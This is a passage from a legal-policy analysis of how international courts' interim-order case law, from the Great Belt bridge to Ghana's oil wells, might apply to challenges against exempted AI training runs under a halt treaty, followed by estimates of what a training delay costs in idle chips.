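The standard the Court applies could decide a case about a training run. Under a halt treaty, each party would have a fairly clear right that no other party trains above the ceiling without a valid exemption, and that would probably be enough to meet the lower standard. To meet the higher one, the challenger would need some evidence that this exemption was invalid. The Court might reject a request only because the challenger could not get that evidence under the treaty. In 2017 it rejected part of Ukraine's request against Russia because it did not find the claimed rights concerning the financing of terrorism plausible.

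The measure must be linked to the right it is meant to protect. A pause in training would clearly protect a right not to have others train under an invalid exemption, but an order to stop selling chips abroad would not. The Court often also instructs both sides not to aggravate the dispute, but since 2007 it has done so only alongside a more specific measure. A challenger who fails to obtain a pause therefore cannot expect a general order to keep things as they are.

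The remaining conditions are a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning harm to the right at issue that the final judgment could not repair, and urgency, meaning that the harm could really occur before that judgment. Urgency would be much easier to establish than irreparability, because judgments take years and almost any training run would end first. On irreparability, the challenger would argue that its right is that the model should not exist, and that this right would already be violated by the time of the judgment. The applicant's state would reply that the Court can order the developer to delete the weights, and that a model harms nobody until someone uses it.

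None of the five conditions covers the harm a stop would do to the respondent. Unlike the EU courts, the International Court of Justice has no separate step for weighing both sides' interests. A state whose developer would lose a great deal from a pause has to raise that loss another way, for instance by claiming that the pause would itself irreparably harm the state's rights.

### The bridge over the Great Belt

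In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), the Court unanimously refused to stop work on a bridge. Denmark was planning a road and rail link across the Great Belt, one of the straits between the Baltic and the North Sea. The bridge over the main channel would leave 65 metres of clearance for ships. Finland built drill ships and oil rigs that needed more, and claimed a right of free passage for them. Denmark accepted that merchant ships had this right, but denied that a structure up to 170 metres high was a ship.

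Denmark had argued that most of the rigs could leave through another strait or pass under the bridge with part of the drilling tower removed. The Court would not assume that having a less convenient or more expensive alternative justified interfering with the right Finland claimed. It added that an interim order might have been justified if the construction had been expected to block the channel before the judgment.

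Denmark assured the Court that nothing would physically obstruct the channel before the end of 1994, and the Court expected to decide the case by then. The Court put the assurance on record, found that construction would not infringe the claimed right while the case was pending, and refused Finland's request to halt the work.

Finland had a better argument about the years before 1994. The parts of the project depended on one another, so each one Denmark finished would make it harder to change the rest. Construction companies' offers for the main bridge were due to expire in August 1991, and Denmark would soon have to choose a builder. Finland feared that by the time of the judgment there would be no practical way left to let the rigs through.

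The Court replied that, if the bridge turned out to violate Finland's right, it could not rule out a judgment that Denmark must stop the works, modify them or dismantle them. Nothing that Denmark did while the case was pending could improve its legal position. Denmark knew what Finland was claiming and had to decide for itself whether to delay or change the project. (Denmark had argued that dismantling would be excessively burdensome and that Finland could receive only damages, and it had also asked that Finland cover its losses if the Court did order a stop.)

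This answers the legal question fairly, but a half-built bridge can strengthen a state's bargaining position without changing its legal position, because everyone knows that a court will hesitate to order it torn down. Finland and Denmark settled in 1992, with Denmark paying and the bridge keeping its planned height. Because they settled, the Court never had to decide whether it would order a state to dismantle a bridge.

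A state defending a training run could copy Denmark and promise that its developer will not begin, or will not go above the ceiling, before the judgment. The promise would probably defeat the request. However, Denmark's promise delayed nothing, because the builders did not plan to reach that stage for more than three years. A developer planning to train next month would have to postpone the run until the case ended, which would be practical only if the treaty required a judgment within weeks.

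### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

Argentina made a similar request against Uruguay in May 2006. Uruguay had authorised the Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Botnia each to build a large pulp mill on the river that forms the border between the two countries. A 1975 treaty required each state to notify and consult the other about such projects through a joint river commission. Argentina said Uruguay had not done so.

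Argentina also read the treaty as containing a "no construction" obligation, under which a state planning a project the two states disagreed about had to wait until the Court ruled. On that reading, the treaty itself barred work while Argentina's objection was pending, and an interim order would only have enforced that bar.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), the Court refused by fourteen votes to one to suspend construction. It did not decide whether Argentina's reading of the treaty was correct, because Argentina had not convinced it that a breach would be impossible to remedy at the end of the case. Argentina also had not shown that building the mills would damage the river. Pollution could come only from operating them, and there was no evidence that it would be irreparable. One mill would not open before August 2007 and the other not before June 2008.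 Argentina could make a new request if the facts changed.

The Court repeated its statement from the Danish case that it might order a state to dismantle unlawful works. Uruguay therefore bore all the risks of going ahead, and the mills could not be treated as a fait accompli. Uruguay had warned that a suspension would probably end both projects, together the largest foreign investment in its history. The Court did not rule on that claim, because Argentina's request had already failed.

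The Botnia mill had been operating since November 2007 when the Court delivered its judgment in April 2010 (Payne, 2010). In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but not its duty to protect the river. The vote on the breach was thirteen to one (MercoPress, 2010). Uruguay had argued that Argentina had shown no harm serious enough to justify dismantling the mill (*Global Administrative Law*). The Court considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed in place.

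The judgment also answered the question that the Court had left open in 2006. Uruguay could not build while the two states were negotiating, but it could once the negotiations had failed, because the 1975 treaty did not say that work must stop until the Court had ruled. Drafters who want a challenge to stop a training run should therefore say so in the text. A duty to notify and consult does not imply that work must stop during a challenge, even when the same treaty sends the dispute to the Court.

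Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the Court for drawing an artificial line between procedural and substantive duties, which left Argentina with only a declaration. The same line could hurt a challenger to a training run. If an exemption is invalid because the authority skipped a required inspection, but nobody can show that the model is dangerous, the challenger could win its case and the developer could still keep the weights. This is only one judgment, and the Court might have gone further had it found pollution. Still, the Court's 2006 order had stressed the possibility of dismantling, which proved of little use to Argentina in 2010.

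The Spanish sponsors of the ENCE mill abandoned the project at its original site in September 2006, according to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, two months after the Court had allowed construction to continue.

### The French nuclear tests

Australia obtained an interim order in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973). France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific since 1966, and Australia complained that radioactive fall-out was reaching its territory. France did not attend the hearings and maintained that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction.

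France had refused to tell Australia the dates or the size of the next tests. The Court relied on reports that France had not denied and on a statement in the French parliament, and concluded that there was an immediate possibility of another test. A state that knows a training run is coming, but not when, could make a similar argument.

The evidence of harm was thin. France pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisory committee had found no danger to public health in any of its reports from 1967 to 1972. The Court thought it enough that the information before it did "not exclude the possibility" of irreparable damage from fall-out. By eight votes to six, it indicated that France should avoid tests that deposited fall-out on Australian territory. Australia had made a broader request, covering all atmospheric tests in the region.

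France ignored the order. It exploded the first of five devices on 22 July 1973, exactly a month later, and Australia had detected fall-out from that test by 10 August, its lawyers said in oral argument before the International Court of Justice (1974). France ran another series of tests in the summer of 1974. In its judgment that December, the International Court of Justice (1974) recorded Australia's complaint of a "clear and deliberate breach" but did not rule on it.

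By then the French foreign minister had reportedly announced that France's technology was advanced enough to continue testing underground. The Court's overview of *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* explains that the Court closed the case because France had promised to end atmospheric testing, so Australia had achieved its aim. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. France had kept testing in the atmosphere until it no longer needed to, and a government close to finishing an important model might be tempted to do the same.

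### Whether a training run is more like a mill or a test

A state defending a training run would cite the Pulp Mills case. It would argue that training is only the construction phase and that any danger comes from operating the model. It would add that the Court can forbid the model's use in the final judgment or order the developer to delete the weights, and that until then the developer spends its money at its own risk.

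The comparison works best while the weights stay in one data centre where inspectors can monitor them, because a judgment could still reach a single object, as it could at Botnia's site. If the weights may have left the building, the run looks more like a nuclear test. No order could recover the fall-out that had reached Australia, and a court cannot recall copies of a file if it does not know who has them.

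The timing also makes a training run more like the tests than the mills. When the Court rejected Argentina's request in July 2006, the first mill was at least a year from opening, which left time for a new request. A two-week training run would end before the Court could hear even a first request, and the developer could start using the model the same day the run ended. If the exemption was invalid, each run above the ceiling would also be a complete breach of the treaty, whatever happened to the model afterwards.

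On the facts, a training run is closer to a nuclear test unless the applicant can give a reliable assurance about the weights. A challenger might still lose. The Court required much less evidence from Australia in 1973 than from Argentina in 2006, by which time it had declared its orders binding. Seven judges wrote in a 2008 case between Georgia and Russia that the binding force of these orders obliged the Court to be "all the more vigilant" about the conditions for making them. Few challengers could prove before training that a model will be dangerous, so most challenges to training runs would fail at this point if the Court required proof of the danger itself, as it did with pollution in 2006.

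A court can order some of the work to stop and let the rest continue. In *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2015), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea stopped new oil drilling but let existing drilling continue.

### How often states get what they ask for

Saengkrai and Yüksel collected every request for provisional measures up to the end of 2024. States had made such requests in 60 of the Court's 164 cases. A request often lists several measures, so they counted each measure separately and found 252.

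| What the Court did | Number of measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in full | 38 | 15% |
| Granted in part | 67 | 27% |
| Refused | 135 | 54% |
| Made no decision | 12 | 5% |

The Court also ordered 33 measures that nobody had requested.

Saengkrai and Yüksel then compared the periods before and after *LaGrand*. In cases with a request, states now ask for nearly six measures on average, up from fewer than three. The Court granted at least one measure in two-thirds of the later cases with a request, compared with 39 per cent of the earlier ones, so it has not simply become stricter.

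By contrast, in cases that involve neither armed conflict nor an imminent threat to human life or physical integrity, the estimated probability that the Court refuses a measure rose by about 30 percentage points after 2001, and the probability that it grants one in full fell by about 15. Saengkrai and Yüksel had expected this, because a binding order restricts a state's freedom more than a recommendation does, but they describe it only as a correlation. States may also have started to add weaker requests to their lists, which would raise the refusal rate even if the judges' approach had not changed.

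A dispute over an exempted training run would probably belong to this less successful group. The challenger would argue that the model threatens human life, but it would also have to persuade the Court that the threat was imminent, which would be hard to do for a medical model still in training. Partial success is more likely than a complete stop. When the Court grants only part of a measure, it now mostly narrows the subject matter or places duties on both states. A challenger that asked the Court to end training might therefore get an order that restricts only what the developer may do with the weights.

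### The criticism that the Court picks its conditions

In three recent cases the Court has not applied its full test. It refused Nicaragua's request against Germany, over German support for Israel, without expressly assessing any of the five conditions. It refused Mexico's request against Ecuador because Ecuador had given assurances about the Mexican embassy, so there was no urgency or risk of irreparable prejudice. It refused a request by Equatorial Guinea against France after considering only plausibility. Foysal criticized this "pick and choose" approach on Verfassungsblog in October 2025, and several judges have also objected. Judge Yusuf called the approach unsound, and Judge Nolte spoke of shortcuts.

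The criticism is less serious than it sounds for the outcome of these three cases. The Court refused all three requests, and one failed condition was enough for that, so it did not need to examine the other four. Foysal's practical objection is stronger. A state can make a new request when the facts change, and if the Court skipped jurisdiction and plausibility the first time, it has to start with them the second time. If a challenger learns on day five of a training run that the developer has changed the code, deciding those two questions could take up the rest of the run.

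The shortcuts also make it harder to predict which argument will decide a case. Before it reserves chips, a developer needs to know how likely a stop is, and a challenger needs to know what evidence to collect. A halt treaty could help both by specifying its own test, including how much proof of danger is enough.

### Compliance with the Court's orders

Since *LaGrand*, a state that ignores an interim order breaches international law even if it later wins the case. The clearest example is a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. In 2017 the Court ordered Russia not to maintain limits on the representative institutions of the Crimean Tatars, including the Mejlis, which Russia had banned. In 2024 it found no convincing evidence that the ban was racial discrimination, but held that Russia had violated the order by keeping the ban in place. By the same logic, a state would be in breach if its developer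 finished training in defiance of an order, even if the exemption proved valid.

When a state ignores an order, the Court's usual remedy is only a declaration that it has done so, according to Saengkrai and Yüksel. When Nicaragua violated an order in a border dispute, Costa Rica had to return to the Court for a second one, and the Court still refused to make Nicaragua pay the costs of those proceedings, though four judges thought it should. A declaration several years later is unlikely to deter a government that expects to gain a valuable model from a few more days of training.

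The Court has tried to make violations more visible. Since 2020 it has been able to appoint a committee of three judges to monitor whether the parties are carrying out an order. An amendment to Article 78 of its Rules, in force since 2 February 2026, requires it to publish all or part of the reports that states submit on their compliance as soon as possible. If a party objects, the Court can keep a report confidential. It had published a report by Myanmar before the amendment took effect.

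In a case about a training run, such a report might cover when the developer stopped the chips, how far training had got and where the latest checkpoint was. This could be the first detailed information most other states receive about the run. The developer would probably object that publishing the report would reveal trade secrets, and a government worried about publicity might report as little as it could. The committee depends on information from the parties, so inspectors under the halt treaty would still have to check whether the chips had stopped.

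## How the law of the sea tribunal has ordered partial stops

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg hears disputes between states under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In four cases between 1999 and 2015, a state asked it to stop another state's project until the final decision, and the tribunal ordered less than the state had requested.

### Article 290

Article 290 of the Convention gives ITLOS the power to make interim orders, called provisional measures, and requires states to comply with them promptly. The tribunal may "prescribe" these measures, a stronger word than the "indicate" in the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The conditions are largely those that the Court applies, but ITLOS may order measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to preserve the parties' rights. On the environmental ground, the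 harm need not be irreparable or infringe the challenger's own rights.

A halt treaty could include a similar ground, such as serious harm to public safety. The challenger would then not have to argue that it has a right to a world without the model, but it would still have to produce evidence that the model is dangerous, which is harder.

ITLOS can also act before the arbitrators who will decide a case have been appointed. States that have not accepted the same court go to arbitration, and appointing the arbitrators can take months. Under Article 290(5), a state can ask for provisional measures in the meantime. If the two sides do not agree within two weeks on a court to hear the request, the request goes to ITLOS. Its judges must find that the arbitrators would at first sight have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for them. Once appointed, the arbitrators can change,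 revoke or confirm the order.

If a halt treaty relied on arbitrators chosen for each dispute, it would need a provision like this one, but with a much shorter wait. The two-week wait alone is as long as the medical run from the first section. ITLOS then took 24 to 33 days to issue its orders in the three cases below that fell under this provision.

The tribunal's rules also allow it to order something different from what a party requested. If a challenger asks for a complete stop and the judges find this excessive, they can therefore order a partial stop instead of refusing the request.

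### Oil wells off Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

Ghana had licensed oil companies for years in waters that neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire also claimed. The British company Tullow Oil operated the main project, the TEN field, which was due to produce its first oil in mid-2016, according to Energy Voice's *Ghana blocked from drilling new oil wells in disputed area*. In December 2014 the two states agreed to let a special chamber of ITLOS draw the boundary.

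On 27 February 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to suspend all oil exploration and production in the disputed area until the judgment. In its *Ghana and Cote d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update March 2015* (2015), Tullow told investors to expect the judgment towards the end of 2017, so the suspension could have lasted more than two and a half years. Côte d'Ivoire also wanted Ghana to issue no new permits and to prevent the use of information from its exploration against Ivorian interests.

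ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015) sets out the reasoning in the order of 25 April. The chamber required only that the rights Côte d'Ivoire claimed be plausible, and found that they were. It rejected Côte d'Ivoire's environmental argument because Côte d'Ivoire had not produced enough evidence that Ghana's activities created an imminent risk of serious harm to the sea.

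Côte d'Ivoire's argument about its rights succeeded. Drilling permanently changes the seabed and the rock below it, and the chamber found that no compensation could restore them. Because the area might turn out to be Ivorian, the chamber concluded that Ghana's plans created an imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to Côte d'Ivoire's rights.

Despite this finding, the chamber unanimously ordered only a partial stop. It considered that suspending work where drilling had already taken place would place an undue burden on Ghana. A suspension could cause considerable financial loss to Ghana and its oil companies, and idle equipment could deteriorate and endanger the sea. Ghana had to ensure that no new drilling took place in the disputed area, but work on existing wells could continue. It also had to prevent the use of unpublished exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment and monitor all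 activities in the area strictly and continuously.

Article 290 refers to the rights of both parties, which made it easier for the chamber to consider Ghana's losses. Thomas Mensah, the judge Ghana had appointed to the chamber, approved of the result. The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015) quotes his view that the order "takes due account of the interests and rights of both parties".

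The distinction between old and new wells is imperfect. Pumping oil from an old well is also irreversible, though a court can at least put a price on the oil. The compromise kept the project going, and the TEN field began producing oil in August 2016, about a year before the judgment.

### Applying the Ghana order to a training run

Most parts of the order have an obvious counterpart.

| What Ghana had to do or could do | Counterpart for a training run |
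|---|---|
| Allow no new drilling in the disputed area | Start no new run under the disputed exemption |
| Continue work on existing wells | Continue a run already under way |
| Keep unpublished exploration data from being used to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment | Keep checkpoints, test results and the finished model from being used against the challenger |
| Monitor all activities strictly and continuously | Monitor the chips and the code |
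| Send the chamber a first report within a month | Send the reviewing body a first report within hours |

The comparison does not hold for work that has already begun. Existing wells had done most of their damage to the seabed by April 2015, and letting them produce oil added little. With a training run, the damage the challenger fears comes at the end, because later checkpoints are generally more capable than earlier ones. Allowing every run in progress to finish would let developers complete the disputed model and reward them for starting before anyone could object.

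The amount of computation would be a better dividing line. Under the MIRI draft, a run needs a carve-out only above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a challenge to the medical run's carve-out concerns only the last two-thirds of the training. The reviewing body could let the developer train up to that limit, save a checkpoint and wait. If the developer used 5,000 chips, the body would have almost five days to decide before the developer lost any time. The inspectors would have to approve the first third as a separate run, since the developer might never get permission for the rest.

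The chamber's reasons for sparing the existing wells also apply only in part to a training run. A paused data centre would not pollute the sea, and the developer could resume from a checkpoint but would still lose money on idle chips.

Restricting the use of information from a training run would be harder than it was in Ghana's case. A government can lock away a seismic survey, but engineers who have watched a training run succeed know which methods worked, and they will use that knowledge to plan the next one even if a court forbids it. The wording "to the detriment of" the other state would also cause trouble, since a rival could regard almost any use of a powerful model as detrimental. A ban on using the model before the ruling, except for tests, would leave less to argue about.

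Ghana monitored its own licensees to protect the sea. A challenger to a training run would instead want to know whether the developer was obeying the order, and would be unlikely to take the applicant's word for it. Inspectors whom both sides accept would have to do the monitoring.

### The 2017 judgment on Ghana's conduct

The boundary that the chamber drew in September 2017 put all of Ghana's oil activity on Ghana's side. The ban on new drilling had therefore kept Ghana from drilling new wells in its own waters for almost 29 months. The complete suspension that Côte d'Ivoire wanted would have needlessly stopped the existing wells too.

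Côte d'Ivoire had also asked the chamber to hold Ghana responsible for drilling while the boundary was in dispute. The chamber unanimously rejected all of its claims about the drilling (ITLOS, *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment on 23 September 2017*, 2017).

One of the chamber's reasons would have protected Ghana even if it had lost the area. The chamber held, in a passage reproduced in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law decisions, that its judgment gave one state's claim priority over the other's and did not merely declare who had been right. Activities before the judgment therefore could not violate the winner's sovereign rights if both states had claimed the area in good faith. A state that goes ahead risks much less under this reasoning than under that of the International Court of Justice, which had told Denmark and Uruguay that they were building at their own risk.

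Under this reasoning, a developer that trained in good faith under a disputed exemption would have done nothing unlawful, even if the reviewing body later found the exemption invalid. The developer would have a fairly strong argument for keeping the weights. Drafters who do not want this result should provide that a ruling against an exemption applies from the day the authority granted it, or at least from the day of the challenge.

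Côte d'Ivoire also relied on Article 83(3) of the Convention. Until neighbouring states agree on a boundary, the article requires them to make every effort to enter into practical provisional arrangements and "not to jeopardize or hamper" the final agreement. Côte d'Ivoire read this as a ban on all unilateral oil activity in the disputed area. It cited an arbitration in which, by its account, Guyana was held responsible for drilling a single well in waters that later proved to be Guyanese. Ghana replied that the Convention's drafters had chosen not to impose a moratorium. It added that the activity in the Guyana case was entirely new, whereas Ghana was continuing what it had done for decades.

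The chamber treated both parts of Article 83(3) as duties about how states behave, not guarantees of a result. Côte d'Ivoire could not complain that Ghana had failed to negotiate a provisional arrangement, because it had never proposed one and had only demanded that Ghana stop. Ghana had not hampered an agreement either, since it had suspended activities after the 2015 order and had worked only in waters that proved to be its own. But the chamber added that it would have been "preferable" if Ghana had stopped when Côte d'Ivoire first asked.

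A halt treaty with a similar clause would require both states to look for interim terms before going to court. A challenger would then be unwise to demand only a complete stop. The clause would help only if the talks were very short, because otherwise the developer could finish the run while its government was still negotiating.

Finally, Côte d'Ivoire claimed that Ghana had disobeyed the 2015 order. Ghana thought that "new drilling" meant new wells, while Côte d'Ivoire thought it meant any cutting of rock that was not already in progress on 25 April 2015. Côte d'Ivoire counted 15 campaigns of activity on the TEN field over the following 17 months. In one, a rig drilled nearly 1,400 metres further down a well that Ghana regarded as existing. Côte d'Ivoire also said that Ghana had refused to hand over documents about the work until the president of the chamber intervened. The chamber found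 that Ghana had not violated the order.

An order of "no new training" would be at least as easy to dispute. A developer might argue that neither resuming from a checkpoint after a hardware failure nor further training a model whose main run has ended counts as new. An order that set a maximum number of FLOP and the hour from which that limit applied would leave less room for dispute.

### A limit on experimental fishing

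The earliest of the four cases concerned a research programme. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had set up a commission in 1993 to manage the southern bluefin tuna. When they could no longer agree on quotas, Japan began an experimental fishing programme in 1998 and caught more tuna than its last agreed share. Japan said it needed the programme to find out how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand thought the extra catch might endanger the stock, and began arbitration on 15 July 1999. Two weeks later they asked ITLOS to stop the experiment.

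The order of 27 August 1999 in ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* let Japan continue experimental fishing if it counted the catch against its quota or if Australia and New Zealand agreed. Each state had to keep its annual catch within its last agreed quota, which was 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. The tuna already caught in the 1999 experiment also counted against Japan's quota, for that year or the next.

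Japan had told the judges that the 1999 programme would end on 31 August. The order came four days before that, so it could hardly affect that season's fishing. Its main effects were to make Japan deduct the experimental catch afterwards and to limit the programmes planned for 2000 and 2001.

An applicant who wants an exemption for safety research would argue, much as Japan did, that only the disputed activity can provide the missing knowledge. An order like the one in the tuna case would let the run proceed if the applicant's state gave up an equal amount of other training. Neither treaty draft gives states a national computing quota from which the run could be deducted. Even with such a quota, the exchange would make less sense than it did for fish. A tonne of tuna left uncaught in 2000 roughly makes up for a tonne caught in 1999, but forgoing a hundred small training runs does not make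 up for a large one.

The order lasted eleven months, until the arbitrators revoked it on 4 August 2000. They decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because the 1993 convention that set up the tuna commission excluded compulsory arbitration. They added that the states could not simply disregard the order's effects. ITLOS had considered Japan's objection a year earlier and found that, at first sight, the arbitrators would have jurisdiction. Japan had therefore been under a binding limit in a case that the arbitrators had no power to decide. If a run lasts two weeks, the same mistake could make the applicant lose the whole run.

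### Two projects that went ahead

ITLOS's *The MOX plant case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001) arose from a new factory at Sellafield, on the English side of the Irish Sea. The factory would make MOX, a nuclear fuel that reuses plutonium left over from reprocessing. In November 2001, Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend the British authorisation before the factory opened in December. Ireland argued that some radioactive discharge would be unavoidable and irreversible once plutonium entered the factory. Britain replied that the discharges would be tiny and that starting up could be reversed, although dismantling the factory would be difficult and expensive.

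ITLOS refused to suspend the authorisation. Britain had promised that the factory would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea, and that no MOX fuel would leave it before October 2002. The judges recorded these promises and saw no urgent need for a suspension in the short time before the arbitrators could take over. But they considered cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, and ordered the two governments to consult at once and exchange information about the possible effects on the Irish Sea.

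Britain's promises covered shipments by sea to and from the factory, but allowed the factory to begin operating. A developer could similarly promise to keep the weights in the data centre until the ruling while it continues training. Such a promise would give a challenger much less than Ireland got, unless inspectors controlled the network connections, because Ireland could at least watch for ships leaving Sellafield, while a challenger could not see a file leave a data centre.

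No court decided whether the factory harmed the Irish Sea. The arbitrators suspended the case in 2003 over a question of European law, and Ireland eventually withdrew it.

Malaysia had somewhat more success against Singapore in 2003. Singapore was reclaiming land at both ends of the Straits of Johor, the narrow waters between the two countries, and Malaysia wanted the work stopped. The judges found that the work might harm the marine environment. In its unanimous order, ITLOS (2003) required the two states to promptly appoint independent experts to study the effects. The experts had a year to report and propose remedies. Singapore had to share information and give Malaysia a full opportunity to comment, and it could not carry out the work in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice or serious environmental harm.

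Singapore presented the ruling as a victory. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* pointed out that the tribunal had not ordered Singapore to stop and that Singapore had already agreed to a joint study. Singapore had also promised at the hearing to take no irreversible step in the part of the site off the island of Tekong until the study was complete.

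The study affected the outcome. The experts found harm, including pollution of Malaysian coastal waters, and in the settlement of April 2005 Singapore agreed to change the shape of the new shoreline at Tekong. The reclamation took years, so the shoreline could still be changed when the experts reported.

A year-long study would take too long to be useful for a training run, but experts already in place could test checkpoints during the run. The promise about Tekong would also be worth copying. A developer could promise to pause at an agreed stage, perhaps before the post-training that turns the raw model into a usable product, and to resume only after the experts had reported. This would work only if the model were still harmless at that stage, which the experts would have to confirm.

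### How much scientific uncertainty was enough

Environmental lawyers often cite the tuna order as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that measures against serious harm should not be postponed for lack of full scientific certainty. Someone challenging a training run would want to rely on that principle, because they could rarely prove in advance that a model will be dangerous.

The tuna order gives some support to a precautionary approach. The judges wrote that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, and that the states should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. On that basis they imposed binding catch limits. Australia and New Zealand had also asked them to order all three states to follow the precautionary principle when fishing, but the judges left this out of the order.

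The uncertainty in that case was narrow. All three states accepted that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history. They disagreed about whether the experiment would make things worse and whether existing conservation measures had helped. The tribunal also set the limits at the levels the states had last agreed on.

The tribunal ordered less when the parties disagreed about whether there was any serious danger. Ireland argued that Britain should have to prove the MOX factory safe, but the judges did not order a suspension. Citing prudence and caution again, they ordered only that the two countries talk. In the Johor case, the possibility of harm was enough for them to order an expert study and some general limits on how Singapore worked. Côte d'Ivoire's environmental evidence was too weak to justify a stop, so on that evidence the judges ordered only monitoring and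 cooperation, again citing prudence and caution. Their ban on new drilling in that case did not rest on scientific uncertainty, because nobody doubts that a drill makes a permanent hole.

These four cases suggest that an unproven risk is usually enough for orders to share information, monitor or carry out a study. To get a firm limit on the activity, a challenger has needed either a danger that the other side accepted or a physical change that was certain to happen. Four cases are a small sample, however, and the MOX order also depended on Britain's promises and on how soon the arbitrators would take over.

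A challenger under a halt treaty would say that its case is like the tuna case. By joining the treaty, all parties accepted that very large training runs are dangerous, and they agreed on the FLOP ceiling just as the parties in the tuna case had agreed on quotas. The applicant would answer that the treaty's parties also agreed on exemptions, because some large runs do not pose this danger, so the dispute is closer to the one about the MOX factory.

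The challenger has the better argument if it can show that the run goes beyond what the exemption covers, for example because the developer is training a medical model on large amounts of computer code. The ceiling then applies, and the parties have already accepted that runs above it are dangerous. If the challenger merely disagrees with the authority's assessment of a run that the exemption does cover, it is in Ireland's position and would probably get information and monitoring. Drafters could strengthen the challenger's position by requiring the applicant, when an interim order is sought, to show that a run above the ceiling is safe. Ireland asked for the burden of proof to be placed this way in 2001, but nothing in the Convention required it.

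## What a delay costs the applicant

The special chamber let work on Ghana's existing wells continue partly because stopping it would have been expensive. A developer facing a pause in training will make the same argument, and the reviewing body needs a way to check the figures. The developer loses money during a pause because its chips lose value, interest and lease payments continue, staff draw their salaries, and engineers have to restart the run. It also loses time against its competitors, and the people who would have used the model have to wait for it.

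### The price of idle chips

A short formula gives the money lost on chips:

net idle cost = chips × hours × hourly value × (1 − share of value recovered through other work)

The hourly value is the market price of renting one chip for an hour. Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips and a challenge holds them up for sixty days, or 144 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the gross cost is $432 million. If the chips do other work that earns 80 per cent of their usual value, the developer loses about $86 million.

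Three dollars is close to the late-2026 rental price of an H100, but Nvidia's newer chips cost far more to rent. The table uses the rental prices for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Price per hour | Gross cost of the delay | Net cost if other work recovers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $425 million | $85 million |
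| H200 | $6.88 | $991 million | $198 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $1.37 billion | $274 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $1.56 billion | $312 million |

Newer chips do more work per hour, so a run of a given size needs fewer of them. The lower rows therefore describe larger runs. The result also depends on whose prices are used. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An applicant would naturally quote the advertised price, which raises the gross cost from $395 million to $508 million.

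The example run is much larger than the MIRI draft is likely to allow. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in sixty days, more than 250 times that draft's ceiling. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The figures in the table therefore suit a halt with a high ceiling, or an exemption for a very large model.

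The medical run needs about 1.7 million chip-hours, which cost $5 million at the H100 price. Holding its 5,000 chips for sixty days would cost $21 million, four times as much as the training. Even if 80 per cent of that were recovered, the delay would cost about $4 million. For small runs, then, the sensible response to a long suspension is to give up the chips and rent others later.

### What the hourly price already includes

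OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies, whose prices have to cover depreciation, interest and electricity. So a renter that claims both the hourly price and depreciation as losses from a delay counts the depreciation twice.

A developer that owns its chips has to work out the cost itself. In Epoch AI's model, a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $1.4 billion for sixty days. Most of that is the cost of capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts construction and equipment at $38 billion and operation at $0.9 billion a year. On the model's assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, so an owner that switched everything off would save only 7 per cent of the total,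 or less if its power contract set a minimum charge.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The same data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Fortune (2026) reports that the large cloud companies assume five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry believes two or three is more realistic, according to the National Law Review. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

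Rental prices partly support both sides. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, $2.79 in July 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The price fell by more than half in about two years, then was almost the same eight months later. A delay is therefore likely to cost an owner most when its chips are new. Most of this loss occurs because better chips arrive, not because the old ones wear out, so an owner can't make up for idle weeks by using the old chips for longer.

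The loss can also look much smaller in an owner's accounts than at market rental prices. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip that depreciates by $10,000 a year over four years. Sixty days of depreciation on 100,000 such chips is $164 million, or half that if the chips last eight years. The market rental price is the better measure of the loss if the owner could have rented the chips out, but depreciation plus interest is more accurate if nobody would have rented them.

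### Other work for the chips

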